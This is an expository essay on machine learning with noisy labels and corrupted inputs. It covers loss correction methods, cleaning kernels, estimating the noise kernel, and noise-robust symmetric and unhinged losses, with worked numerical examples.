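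The transformed loss also explains why the learned rule changed suddenly when the share of missing positives reached 4/9. If a share m of the positives goes missing, the loss is m for a detected positive and 1 − m for an undetected one, so detection reduces the loss by 1 − 2m. A false alarm always adds a loss of 1. Among patients with a positive test, there are nine sick people for each healthy one, so predicting illness reduces the total loss only while 9(1 − 2m) > 1, or m < 4/9. If more than half of the positives go missing, detecting a sick patient increases the loss.

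The problem is less severe for models that report probabilities. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. In case M, the ideal report is 0.5 for a patient known to be sick and 0 for one known to be healthy. The learner can't tell exactly who is sick, so it reports the halved posteriors, 0.45 at a and 0.10 at b. Because training still favors a higher probability at a than at b, lowering the cut-off can correct the model's decisions. This doesn't work for a learner that outputs only "always 0", because its output no longer distinguishes a from b.

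### Corrupted inputs change the effective model class

Label corruption does not change the set of available models, but attribute corruption does, because the model predicts from the recorded input, which may differ from the true one. When a clerk swaps a and b with probability 0.25, a rule that predicts 1 on a and 0 on b will predict 1 for 75% of the patients whose true result is a and 25% of those whose true result is b. Its loss on the corrupted data equals the loss on the clean data of a hedging rule that predicts 1 with those probabilities.

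| Rule applied to the record | Chance of predicting 1 when the truth is a | Chance of predicting 1 when the truth is b | Clean risk | Risk on swapped data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on a, 0 on b | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.325 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0 on a, 1 on b | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.675 |

The learner in effect chooses among two constant rules and two hedges, and can no longer choose the sharp rule with a risk of 0.15. Smoothing raises the risk of the good rule and lowers the risk of the bad one, which is why noise could lower the best achievable risk in a class that contained only the bad rule.

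Despite the corruption, the learner still picks the rule "1 on a, 0 on b", so its error rate on clean inputs is 0.15. If the same clerk also handles the test results after deployment, the error rate is the corrupted Bayes risk, 0.325. Heavier noise changes the learned rule. Once the swap probability passes 3/7, most patients with a recorded b are ill as well, so the learner predicts 1 for everyone, with a clean risk of 0.45. Past 4/7 it learns the reversed rule, with a clean risk of 0.85.

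For other losses the smoothing can have a subtler effect. Suppose a model predicts a number y as w·x, and the recorded input is x + n, where n is independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The expected squared error on the recorded input is

average of (w(x + n) − y)² = average of (wx − y)² + w²σ².

Training on noisy inputs is therefore equivalent to training on clean inputs with a penalty on large values of w, a method called ridge regression. If y always equals x, and both x and the noise have variance 1, the learner minimises (1 − w)² + w² and picks w = 1/2 instead of 1. The corrupted Bayes risk is 0.5 and the clean risk of the learned model is 0.25, although the best clean model would make no errors.

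The penalty comes from smoothing the model's loss. Smoothing the model itself would change nothing here, because the prediction w(x + n) averages to wx. Williamson and Cranko stress that noise smooths the composed set ℓ∘H, not H, and they think its effect on H would be challenging to understand directly. Saying that attribute corruption changes the model class is therefore a little loose. It is accurate for zero-one loss with hedging rules, but with squared loss the change looks more like an added penalty. Because that penalty is never negative, noise can't lower the risk of any linear model. The regression example therefore also shows that a restricted class can satisfy the data processing inequality without meeting van Rooyen's condition.

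### The bridge between information and risk

The classical inequality is often stated as the claim that processing data can't increase the information in them. Williamson and Cranko reconcile this with the equality by explaining that its two sides measure information differently. They build on an argument that the statistician Morris DeGroot made in 1962. People use information to make decisions, and decisions can lead to losses, so a useful measure of information has to take account of what someone will do with it. DeGroot's measure is the reduction in Bayes risk that an observation brings. In the two-input problem, the best constant rule has a risk of 0.45 and the clean test lowers this to 0.15, a reduction of 0.30. After the clerk's swaps, the reduction is only 0.125.

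Williamson and Cranko define the information in an experiment E relative to a set F of functions. Each f in F gives every input x a score f_y(x) for each class y, and the information is the highest total average score that any f can reach when the inputs for class y come from E_y, the distribution of inputs in that class:

I_F(E) = sup over f in F of Σ over y of the average of f_y(x) when x comes from E_y.

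If the scores are the negatives of the losses in ℓ∘H, with each class weighted by its prior probability, then the highest score is minus the lowest risk. This is their information–risk bridge:

Bayes risk of ℓ∘H = −I_F(E).

Choosing a measure of information is thus equivalent to choosing a loss, a prior and possibly a model class. Many familiar measures fit this pattern, including total variation distance. For two equally likely classes under zero-one loss, the unconstrained Bayes risk is half of one minus the total variation distance between the classes' distributions. Suppose that half of all patients are ill, and a test is positive for 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The distance between the two groups is 0.7, so the Bayes risk is 0.15.

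If a clerk swaps a quarter of the results, the positive rates become 65% and 30%. The distance halves to 0.35, and the Bayes risk rises to 0.325. In the classical account, the noise has destroyed half of the information. We can also get 0.35 from the clean test by measuring it with functions whose scores for positive and negative results differ by at most one half, instead of at most one. Smoothing any function between 0 and 1 with the clerk's kernel produces such a function. The inequality shows a loss because it uses the same measure before and after the noise, while the equality includes the noise in the measure.

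Blackwell's theorem implies that one experiment is better than another, in his sense, exactly when it contains at least as much information by every unconstrained measure in Williamson and Cranko's family. A single measure, such as the mutual information between inputs and labels, can't establish this.

### Corruptions that depend on more than one thing

Iacovissi and colleagues work out the new minimisation set for each combination in their taxonomy. In all of them, the label part of the kernel acts on the loss and the input part then acts on the result. The combinations differ in the information that each part uses.

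| Recorded input depends on | Recorded label depends on | What happens to the loss of each model |
|---|---|---|
| True input | True label | A new loss table, then smoothing over inputs |
| True input and label | True label | The smoothing differs between classes |
| True input | True input and label | The loss table differs between inputs |
| True label | True input and label | The model makes predictions for inputs drawn from the label |
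| True input and label | True input | The true label no longer affects the target |
| True label | True input | The input and the label exchange roles |
| True input and label | True input and label | All of these changes are possible |

For example, the loss table for the rearrest records varies with the input. With the miss rates assumed earlier, the average loss for a black reoffender is 0.1 if flagged and 0.9 if not. For a white reoffender, the losses are 0.2 and 0.8. Correctly flagging a reoffender therefore reduces the average loss by 0.8 in the black group but by only 0.6 in the white group, although in the clean problem it reduces the loss by 1 in both. Training on these records gives the groups different weights even though nobody chose to do so.

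If a program writes the labels from the inputs alone, the new loss doesn't involve the true label. It penalizes the model for disagreeing with the program. This is still a coherent way to evaluate a model, but correcting the program's mistakes would worsen the model's score.

This interpretation fails when the corrupted input depends only on the true label and the corrupted label depends only on the original input. Suppose an image generator replaces each photograph with a new picture based on its true label, while a program assigns the new label by looking at the original photograph. The new function takes a clean photograph x and its true label y, and averages the loss of h on pictures generated from y, using labels that the program might give to x. h never makes a prediction for x itself. The Bayes risks on the two sides are still equal, but Iacovissi and colleagues conclude that the function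 on the right-hand side can no longer serve as an evaluation of the model's performance.

When both parts of the kernel depend on both the input and the label, the corruption provably acts on the distribution like a joint corruption that doesn't split into parts. The label part still changes the loss and the input part changes the whole minimisation set, but there is generally no simpler description of how the distribution changes.

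### What one needs to know to use the equality

Iacovissi and colleagues assume a bounded loss so that they can change the order of averaging when there are infinitely many possible examples. This assumption covers zero-one loss but not log loss. Williamson and Cranko show that for attribute noise the loss only needs to be non-negative, a condition that log loss meets, so the boundedness assumption probably matters little in practice.

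Having to know the kernel is a bigger problem, because the transformed loss is different for each kernel, even among kernels that produce identical data. The three explanations for the rearrest records (missed arrests, wrongful arrests, and records that depend only on the group) give the following losses for the black group.

| Kernel | Reoffender, flagged | Reoffender, not flagged | Non-reoffender, flagged | Non-reoffender, not flagged |
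|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed arrests | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrongful arrests | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Group only | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Half of the group reoffends, so under all three kernels the average loss is 0.55 for flagging everyone and 0.45 for flagging nobody. The training data and the learned model are also identical. But the objective strongly rewards correct predictions under "missed arrests", while under "group only" it does not depend on what anyone did. We therefore can't tell which objective a data set encodes without specifying how the errors arose.

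Iacovissi and colleagues describe their comparisons of corruption types as qualitative. Given P and κ, the equality gives the exact corrupted Bayes risk, as in the examples above. But it doesn't bound how far that risk can be from the clean Bayes risk, or how badly the learned model will do on clean data. Those bounds require quantitative results about the particular kernel. Inverting the transformation so that the learner minimises the original loss also requires knowing the kernel, and it works only if the kernel hasn't erased the distinctions the learner needs.

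## When can the loss be corrected to undo the corruption?

Corrupting the labels changes the loss that the developer is effectively minimizing. A developer who knows the kernel can therefore choose a training loss that the corruption turns into the intended one. This method, called loss correction, is exact for most label kernels given enough data, but it is much harder when the inputs are corrupted.

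### Backward correction

Suppose a true 1 becomes a 0 with probability ρ₁ and a true 0 becomes a 1 with probability ρ₀. Write ℓ(p, y) for the loss of a prediction p when the label is y. We want a corrected loss L whose average over the possible recorded labels equals the original loss, whatever the true label is:

(1 − ρ₁)·L(p, 1) + ρ₁·L(p, 0) = ℓ(p, 1)

ρ₀·L(p, 1) + (1 − ρ₀)·L(p, 0) = ℓ(p, 0)

These are two linear equations in two unknowns. Multiplying the first by 1 − ρ₀ and the second by ρ₁, then subtracting, eliminates L(p, 0). The other unknown follows in the same way:

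L(p, 1) = ((1 − ρ₀)·ℓ(p, 1) − ρ₁·ℓ(p, 0)) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

L(p, 0) = ((1 − ρ₁)·ℓ(p, 0) − ρ₀·ℓ(p, 1)) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

If both flip rates equal σ, the two formulas become one, where ȳ is the label other than y:

L(p, y) = ((1 − σ)·ℓ(p, y) − σ·ℓ(p, ȳ)) / (1 − 2σ)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proposed this method for two classes in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), and van Rooyen and Williamson generalised it to other corruptions. With more classes, there is one equation for each true label. Multiplying the list of losses by the inverse of the kernel's table solves these equations, and this inverse is called a reconstruction matrix. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues named the method backward correction in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) because it goes one step back through the noise.

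In case S, where every label flips with probability 0.2, and case M, where half of the true 1s appear as 0s, the zero-one loss becomes:

| Recorded label and prediction | Ordinary loss | Corrected for case S | Corrected for case M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded 1, predict 1 | 0 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Recorded 1, predict 0 | 1 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Recorded 0, predict 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Recorded 0, predict 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |

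For case M, the formulas simplify to L(p, 1) = 2ℓ(p, 1) − ℓ(p, 0) and L(p, 0) = ℓ(p, 0). Each recorded positive stands for two ill patients, one of whom is hidden among the recorded 0s. The term 2ℓ(p, 1) counts both patients, and the term −ℓ(p, 0) cancels the loss that the hidden patient adds by being recorded as healthy.

At input a, 45% of the case M records are 1s. The average corrected loss there is 0.45 × (−1) + 0.55 × 1 = 0.10 for predicting 1 and 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.90 for predicting 0. These equal the clean risks. The learner now predicts illness after a positive test, and its clean risk falls from 0.55 to 0.15.

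The corrected risk equals the clean risk for every model, so backward correction works with any model class, including one that doesn't contain the best rule. In case S, correction wasn't needed to choose a rule, but it still matters for estimating probabilities. Without it, a model trained with log loss would output 0.74 at a and 0.32 at b instead of 0.9 and 0.2.

### Negative losses

A corrected loss can be negative even if the original never is, but this is harmless for zero-one loss. Adding a constant to the loss of every prediction for a given recorded label doesn't change which model is best, so in case M we can add 1 to both losses for a recorded 1. Mistakes then have a loss of 3 on recorded 1s and 1 on recorded 0s, and correct predictions have a loss of 0. This is the same as ordinary training with recorded 1s weighted three times as heavily as recorded 0s. The second method of Natarajan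 and colleagues uses weights of this kind, and they proved that some standard weighted algorithms, such as weighted logistic regression, tolerate label noise. On one synthetic data set, their methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted.

Backward correction starts with a surrogate, a smooth loss used in place of zero-one loss because it is easier to minimise, and corrects it for noise. In the weighting method, we first work out how the noise changes zero-one loss and only then introduce a surrogate.

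Log loss shows what can go wrong with the first order. If a model outputs the log-odds z of label 1, its log loss is log(1 + eᶻ) − yz. The label y appears only in the last term, so backward correction amounts to replacing the recorded label with a different number. In case M, a recorded 1 becomes 2 and a recorded 0 stays 0, so the average label at a is 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, as it should be. In case S, a recorded 1 becomes 4/3 and a recorded 0 becomes −1/3, and the average at a is again 0.9.

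The corrected loss for a recorded 1 in case M is log(1 + eᶻ) − 2z, which falls without limit as z grows. With unlimited data this doesn't matter, because the recorded 0s at the same input keep z from growing too large. But in a finite sample of photographs, each input may appear only once. A flexible network can then make its training loss arbitrarily negative by raising z for a single recorded 1.

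Van Rooyen and Williamson prove that the corrected loss is still convex in z for canonical losses, a large family in which the label appears only in a linear term. Convexity means that the loss has no separate local minima for an algorithm to get stuck in. The result holds even when the reconstruction matrix has negative entries, which earlier researchers had stated would rule out convexity. For linear models, standard algorithms can therefore minimize a corrected canonical loss.

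### When the kernel has no inverse

The formulas fail when ρ₀ + ρ₁ = 1. The recorded label is then 1 with the same probability whether the true label is 1 or 0, so it contains no information about the true label. If the sum is above 1, the recorded labels are informative but misleading, and the correction reverses them. For example, when every label is wrong, the formula gives L(p, 1) = ℓ(p, 0).

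With more than two classes, a kernel can lose some distinctions and keep others. Suppose an annotator recognises cats but labels every husky and wolf by tossing a coin between "husky" and "wolf". No correction can recover a loss that treats huskies and wolves differently. A loss that only distinguishes cats from the other two can still be corrected, even though the kernel has no inverse. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, note that without an inverse, two different clean distributions can produce the same distribution of corrupted data. If no single model is best for both, even unlimited data can't guarantee that a learner finds the best one.

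The recorded labels can come from a different set than the true ones. Van Rooyen and Williamson require only a left inverse, a matrix that recovers the clean probabilities from the corrupted ones. This covers missing labels and partial labels, where an annotator lists several classes, including the right one. Suppose the register in case M left half of the positives blank instead of recording them as 0s. One valid correction doubles the loss on recorded 1s, keeps the loss on recorded 0s and ignores the blanks. It has no negative terms, because labels that are visibly missing are easier to correct for than false ones.

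Some kernels are barely invertible. If ρ₀ + ρ₁ = 0.98, the correction divides by 0.02, which makes the corrected losses about 50 times as large and greatly increases the number of examples needed. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing the kernel's table with the identity, the table for no noise, before inverting it, but this introduces bias. In case M, an equal mixture would correct for a missing-positive rate of 0.25, and the model would predict 0.6 at a instead of 0.9.

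### Forward correction

Forward correction leaves the records alone and applies the noise to the model's prediction. The model reports a probability q that the true label is 1. The kernel turns this into a probability that the recorded label is 1,

q̃ = (1 − ρ₁)·q + ρ₀·(1 − q),

and the ordinary loss compares q̃ with the record. In case M, q̃ is q/2. The records at a are best predicted by q̃ = 0.45, which the model achieves by reporting q = 0.9. After training, the developer removes the noise step and uses q.

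This correction needs no matrix inversion, and with log loss the corrected loss is never negative. Patrini and colleagues prove that its minimiser is the same as on clean data if the kernel is invertible and the loss is proper composite, which roughly means that expected loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities. Log loss and squared loss are both proper composite.

The guarantee is weaker than for backward correction because it covers only the minimiser and requires a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. Suppose that in case M the class contains only two models. Both output 0.2 at b, but one outputs 0.5 at a and the other outputs 0.9999.

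| Report at a | Clean log loss at a | Forward-corrected loss at a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.9999 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The cautious model is better on clean data, because the overconfident one predicts illness with near certainty for a group of patients of whom 10% are healthy. Forward correction still ranks the overconfident model higher. It accounts for half of the positives being recorded as 0, so it barely penalises a confident prediction of illness when the recorded label is 0. Backward correction would rank the cautious model higher.

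A network trained with a forward-corrected loss can also overfit. *Label Noise* (2023) addresses this by putting a lower bound on the loss during training, because noise limits how low any model's risk on the records can be. In case S, even a model given every true label would have an expected log loss of about 0.50 on the recorded labels. A network that memorises the records can bring its forward-corrected training loss down to 0.22 by predicting with certainty that each recorded label is true. A training loss well below 0.50 is therefore a sign of memorisation.

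### Importance weighting

Covariate shift changes how often each input appears but leaves the labels at each input alone, so here a developer can simply reweight the examples. Each one gets the weight

w(x) = P(x) / P̃(x),

the ratio of its input's clean probability to its corrupted one. In the earlier example, the class contained only the two constant rules and 80% of the training inputs were b. The weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for b. They restore the clean risks of 0.45 for "always 1" and 0.55 for "always 0", and the learner chooses correctly.

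Weighting requires absolute continuity, which means that anything possible under the clean distribution must also be possible under the corrupted one. If the corruption had removed every a from the training data, the weight for a would be 0.5/0, and we could not learn what happens at a by reweighting the b's.

Researchers have extended the method to weights P(x, y)/P̃(x, y), which can also correct label noise. In case M these weights are 2 for a recorded 1 and 0.1/0.55 = 0.18 for a recorded 0 at a. They are never negative, but computing them requires the clean probability of illness at a, which is what the learner is trying to estimate. They also fail in some cases that backward correction handles. Suppose the true label at a is always 1 and a clerk reverses every label. The pair (a, 1) then never appears in the records, so its weight is undefined, but a developer who knows this can reverse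 the labels again.

### The cleaning kernel

Iacovissi and colleagues look for one method that covers their whole taxonomy. Instead of inverting the kernel's table, they use Bayes' rule to calculate which clean examples could have produced a given record. When there are finitely many examples, the probability that a record z̃ came from the clean example z is

κ†(z | z̃) = P(z)·κ(z̃ | z) / P̃(z̃).

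This Bayesian inverse, κ†, is called the cleaning kernel. The corrected loss of a record is the average of the original loss over the clean examples it may have come from, weighted by their probabilities under κ†. For every model, the expected corrected loss on corrupted data equals the clean risk, by the same swapping of sums as in the data processing equality. The entries of κ† are probabilities, so none are negative. κ† also exists even when κ has no ordinary inverse.

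However, the formula contains P, so cleaning the data requires knowing the clean distribution, as the paper acknowledges. A test on case S shows that this requirement is much more demanding than it may look.

For corruption of the labels alone, Iacovissi and colleagues take the cleaning kernel to be a table from recorded labels to true labels, calculated from the overall share of each label. Their worked example does this for symmetric noise. (The kernel printed there has σ and 1 − σ exchanged, but both of the inverses given with it are right for noise that flips labels with probability σ.) In case S, 55% of the true labels are 1, so a recorded 1 is truly a 1 with probability 0.55 × 0.8/0.53 = 0.83. But their general definition, applied to inputs and labels together, gives something else:

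P(y | x, ỹ) = P(y | x)·κ(ỹ | y) / P̃(ỹ | x).

This depends on x. A recorded 1 is more believable after a positive test than after a negative one.

| Cleaning kernel | Input | Chance that a recorded 1 is truly 1 | Chance that a recorded 0 is truly 1 | Implied probability of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | a | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.675 |
| Labels only | b | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.425 |
| Labels and input | a | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.9 |
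| Labels and input | b | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

The label-only version gives the best rule a risk of 0.375 instead of its clean risk of 0.15. The learner would still choose that rule here, but in other cases it could choose a worse one. Suppose the probability of label 1 were 0.6 at a and 0 at b, with the same noise. Without correction, 56% of the training labels at a would be 1, and the learner would correctly predict 1 there. The label-only correction would lower that figure to 40%, and the learner would wrongly predict 0.

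The version that uses the input x is exact, and Iacovissi and colleagues' theorem on label corruption includes a case that allows for it, in which the loss takes x as an extra argument. But this version requires the clean posterior P(y | x), and a developer who had that would not need to train a model. Backward and forward correction require only κ.

When κ is known, the learner can get around the circularity by guessing the posterior, cleaning the labels with the guess, fitting a new posterior to the cleaned labels and repeating. This procedure is called expectation-maximisation. In case M, starting from a guess of 0.5 at a, it gives 0.63, 0.70, 0.75 and so on, slowly approaching 0.9. It is another way of minimising the forward-corrected log loss, so it doesn't get anything out of the data that forward correction couldn't.

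### Why corrupted inputs are harder

Correcting for wrong labels only requires changing how the loss scores a prediction. But if the inputs are wrong, the model has made its prediction from the wrong input, so the correction has to account for what the model would have predicted from the right one.

Take the clerk who swaps a and b with probability 0.25 and leaves the diagnoses alone. A healthy patient with a recorded a had a true result of a with probability only 0.27, because healthy patients usually test negative. The corrected loss for this record is therefore

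0.27·ℓ(h(a), 0) + 0.73·ℓ(h(b), 0).

The rules "always 1" and "1 on a, 0 on b" both predict 1 for the recorded input a, but the corrected loss is 1 for the first rule and 0.27 for the second. A loss that depends only on the prediction for a cannot give both values. Iacovissi and colleagues make the same point with a small neural network whose outputs are identical across a region of inputs but differ on the corresponding clean inputs.

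They therefore define a generalised loss ℓ̃(h, x, y), which depends on the whole model h. To compute it, they run the model on every clean input that the recorded one may have come from and average the corrected label loss over the resulting predictions. If the class contains a best model for the clean data, that model also minimises the generalised loss on the corrupted data.

The formula assumes that the cleaning kernel splits into an input part and a label part that act independently given the record. This can fail even when the corruption splits that way. Suppose the clerk's swaps and the label flips of case S both occur, and a record shows a positive test in a healthy patient. The chance that only the input is wrong is 44%, that only the label is wrong 37%, and that both are wrong 3%. Learning that one is wrong makes the other more likely to be right, so the two errors are not independent.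 Averaging over all four possible clean examples would still work, but the correction no longer separates into input and label parts.

Some input noise can also be corrected without knowing the clean distribution. For the clerk's swaps, inverting the table gives a corrected loss of 1.5·ℓ(h(a), y) − 0.5·ℓ(h(b), y) when the recorded input is a. In the regression example, subtracting the penalty w²σ² from the training loss moves the learned weight from 1/2 back to 1. Both corrections require more than the model's prediction on the recorded input, since the first also uses its prediction on the other input and the second uses its weight. They are easy to compute here because the first example has only two inputs and the second has only one weight. For a neural network trained on blurred photographs, the equivalent correction would involve running the model on all the sharp photographs that could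 have produced each blurred one.

Iacovissi and colleagues regard their formulas as evidence that standard loss correction may not give accurate learning when the inputs are corrupted, rather than as a practical tool. Their view of loss correction seems right to me in general, though the regression example shows that simple models can be an exception.

### Estimating the kernel

All of these methods need the kernel or something equivalent to it. One way to estimate a label kernel is to use anchor points, which are inputs whose true class is certain. Patrini and colleagues call them perfect examples. If an image is definitely a cat, any other label recorded for it must be an error, so the frequencies of the recorded labels for such images directly estimate the part of the kernel for cats.

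The developer first trains a network without correction, so that it learns to predict the recorded labels. For each class, the developer takes the input that the network most confidently assigns to that class as the anchor point, and uses the network's predicted probabilities for that input as the class's entries in the kernel. The developer then trains again with backward or forward correction. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes the same two-stage procedure. The procedure doesn't require anyone to check labels, but an anchor point must exist for every class, and the network must predict the recorded labels accurately.

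The two-input problem has no anchor points, since a positive test means illness only 90% of the time. If a developer applied the method to the case M records anyway, it would treat a as a certain positive and b as a certain negative. Because 45% of the records at a are 1s, it would conclude that 55% of positives go missing. The corrected model would then report probabilities of 1 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.2. Its decisions would be right, but only by luck, because other kernels fit the same records:

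| Explanation | True 1s recorded as 0 | True 0s recorded as 1 | Probability of label 1 at a | Probability of label 1 at b | Best prediction at a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Case M | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Anchor points | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| False positives only | 0 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |

All four produce 1s in 45% of records at a and 10% at b, so no amount of data from this source can separate them. If the records were in fact clean, the anchor-point correction would raise the risk from 0.275 to 0.325. The assumption that anchor points exist picks out one row, but the records can't confirm that assumption. Van Rooyen and Williamson mention other assumptions that allow estimation from corrupted data alone, such as separability, where the input always determines the true label. The records can't confirm these either. Iacovissi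 and colleagues say that estimating kernels from corrupted data is still an open problem in general.

A small trusted set is usually safer. Suppose doctors re-examine randomly chosen patients until they have found 100 who are ill. The share of those 100 who appear in the register estimates the detection rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Van Rooyen and Williamson describe an alternative for when only a range of possible kernels is known. The developer uses the large corrupted sample to train one corrected model for each of a grid of kernels in that range, then keeps the model that best predicts the trusted labels. The trusted set can be small because it is used only to choose among a few models.

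Rough estimates are often good enough for decisions. In case M, if the developer knows there are no false positives, any estimate of the missing share between 10% and 80% gives the best rule. Probabilities are more sensitive to the estimate. An estimate of 45% instead of 50% would lower the reported probability at a from 0.9 to 0.82. For symmetric noise, van Rooyen and Williamson recommend erring on the low side. If the true flip rate is 0.2, an estimate of 0.3 is twice as far off as an estimate of 0.1 by their measure of the distance between two corrections.

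A trusted set also has to be detailed enough to show how the errors vary. In the rearrest example, the police miss 10% of black reoffenders and 20% of white ones. A developer who checked a random sample without separating the groups would find that 15% of reoffenders escape rearrest. Correcting both groups by this figure turns the recorded rates of 45% and 40% into 53% and 47%. The true rates are equal, but the correction widens the gap from 5 percentage points to about 6.

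## What works when the noise is unknown and the model is a neural network?

Loss correction requires the flip rates, which developers often don't know. Some losses need no correction if the noise is uniform, because such noise doesn't change which model minimises them. But the proofs of this concern the average loss over a whole distribution, whereas a neural network trains on a finite sample and may be large enough to memorise it, including the wrong labels.

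### Losses that uniform noise cannot bend

Suppose there are K classes and each label changes with probability σ to one of the K − 1 others, chosen at random. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss L symmetric if its sum over all possible labels is the same constant C for every prediction u:

L(u, 1) + L(u, 2) + … + L(u, K) = C.

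If the true label is y, the expected loss on the recorded label is (1 − σ)·L(u, y) plus σ/(K − 1) times the sum of the losses for the other labels. By symmetry, that sum is C − L(u, y). Averaging over examples gives

noisy risk = (1 − σK/(K − 1)) · clean risk + σC/(K − 1).

The noise multiplies every model's risk by the same factor and adds the same constant. The factor is positive when σ is below (K − 1)/K, so the best model stays the best for any distribution and model class. With ten classes the limit is 90%, the rate at which all ten recorded labels become equally likely. Zero-one loss is symmetric because any prediction is wrong for exactly K − 1 labels. For two classes, this is the formula used to explain case S.

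Zero-one loss gives a network no useful gradient, so developers usually train with log loss. Log loss isn't symmetric, because its sum over the possible labels grows without limit as any predicted probability approaches zero. Mean absolute error (MAE) is symmetric. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label, written as 1 for the recorded class and 0 for every other class. If the network gives the recorded class probability u_y, the loss is 2 − 2u_y. Since the probabilities add up to 1, summing this loss over all K possible labels always gives 2K − 2.

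The drawback of MAE is that a model trained with it doesn't learn probabilities. At input a, where the label is 1 with probability 0.9, reporting 0.9 gives an expected MAE of 0.36, while reporting 1 gives 0.20. (An appendix by Ghosh and colleagues gives the true probabilities as the minimiser, which is right for squared error but not for MAE.) No loss can both make a model learn the true probabilities from clean data and keep the same minimiser under noise, because a loss that makes the model report 0.9 at a on clean data will make it report 0.74 there on case S data.

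### The unhinged loss and the theorem of Long and Servedio

With linear models, convex losses are easy to minimise. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, propose one that is also symmetric. The label y is 1 or −1, the model outputs a score v whose sign is the prediction, and the loss is 1 − yv. This loss is symmetric because its values for the two labels add up to 2, whatever the score. They call it the unhinged loss because it is the hinge loss of support vector machines without the floor at zero. Up to scaling and shifting, no other convex loss is symmetric, because if a function and a constant minus that function are both convex, the function must be a straight line. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) extends this uniqueness to many classes, under some further conditions.

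An earlier theorem seemed to rule out such a loss. Boosting algorithms combine many weak rules into a weighted vote, and most minimise a convex potential, a smooth convex loss that falls towards zero as the score for the right label grows. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that for any convex potential and any nonzero rate of random label flips, there is a simple data set that the booster learns without noise but can't learn to better than 50% accuracy with it. Neither stopping early nor limiting the total size of the weights helps.

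Three points are enough to show this. All three have positive true labels, and we score them with a linear model that has weights (w₁, w₂) and no constant term. With 20% of the labels flipped, log loss is lowest at weights of about (1.64, 2.60).

| Point | Share of the data | Score with log loss | Score with unhinged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/4 | 1.64 | 0.29 |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 1/4 | 0.73 | 0.024 |
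| (0.05, −0.05) | 1/2 | −0.05 | 0.013 |

The model trained with log loss is wrong on half of the data, although the weights (1, 0) would classify every point correctly. When a flipped label contradicts a high score, the loss is large, which keeps the first point's score from growing. The first weight therefore stays small and adds only 0.08 to the other two scores. The second point then needs a large second weight, which pushes the third point's score below zero. Without noise, both weights could grow until all three points were classified correctly.

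The unhinged loss avoids this problem because it isn't a convex potential. It has no lower bound, so for an example whose true label is positive, raising the score v keeps reducing the loss when the recorded label is right, which offsets the increase when the label is wrong. The average loss for such an example is 1 − (1 − 2σ)v, which is still linear in v. Van Rooyen and colleagues drew 800 training examples from a version of the three-point problem and flipped 40% of the labels. Over 125 trials, training with the unhinged loss led to no errors, while training with the hinge loss led to an average error rate of 42%.

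Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, replied that a loss can be robust to noise and still produce a bad classifier. Minimising the unhinged loss points the weights in the direction of the average example, after each example is multiplied by its label. They moved two of the three points, to about (0.05, 1) and (0.05, −0.1). The average then points so far upwards that the third point, which makes up half of the data, gets a negative score even without noise. Noise does no further damage, so the loss still counts as robust. They add that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data. The results of van Rooyen and colleagues are mixed. On one real data set, the unhinged loss had an error rate of 19% with clean labels, against 5% for the hinge loss. With 20% of the labels flipped, its error rate was still 19%, while that of the hinge loss had risen to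 21%.

Many researchers have read the 2010 theorem too broadly. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects examples, including the claim that convex functions are not robust to noise. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, trace the failure to the model class, linear separators, rather than to the loss or the algorithm. If the model could score each of the three points separately, minimizing log loss would give each a score of 1.39, the log-odds of an 80% chance, and every prediction would be right. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove more generally that when the class contains every function, any reasonable convex loss tolerates uniform label flips, because such flips never move a posterior across one half. They also note that a richer class needs more data.

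### Noise that is not uniform

When the flip rate depends on the true class, a symmetric loss weights the classes differently. With two classes, the true 1s contribute (1 − 2ρ₁) times their clean loss and the true 0s contribute (1 − 2ρ₀) times theirs, each plus a constant. In case M, half of the true 1s are recorded as 0s, so the weight on the true 1s is zero. A network trained with MAE on those records would learn to predict 0 for everyone, as it would with an ordinary loss.

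Ghosh and colleagues prove a guarantee for class-conditional noise, but it requires some model in the class to have zero clean loss. The correct label must also be recorded more often than any particular wrong label, and the loss must be bounded. Suppose 45% of positives are recorded as 0s. If a positive test always meant illness, 55% of the records at input a would be 1s and the learner would correctly predict 1. In the two-input problem, a positive test means illness only 90% of the time, so 49.5% of the records at a are 1s and the learner predicts 0. The guarantee therefore fails when classes overlap, and ambiguous cases are often the ones that people mislabel.

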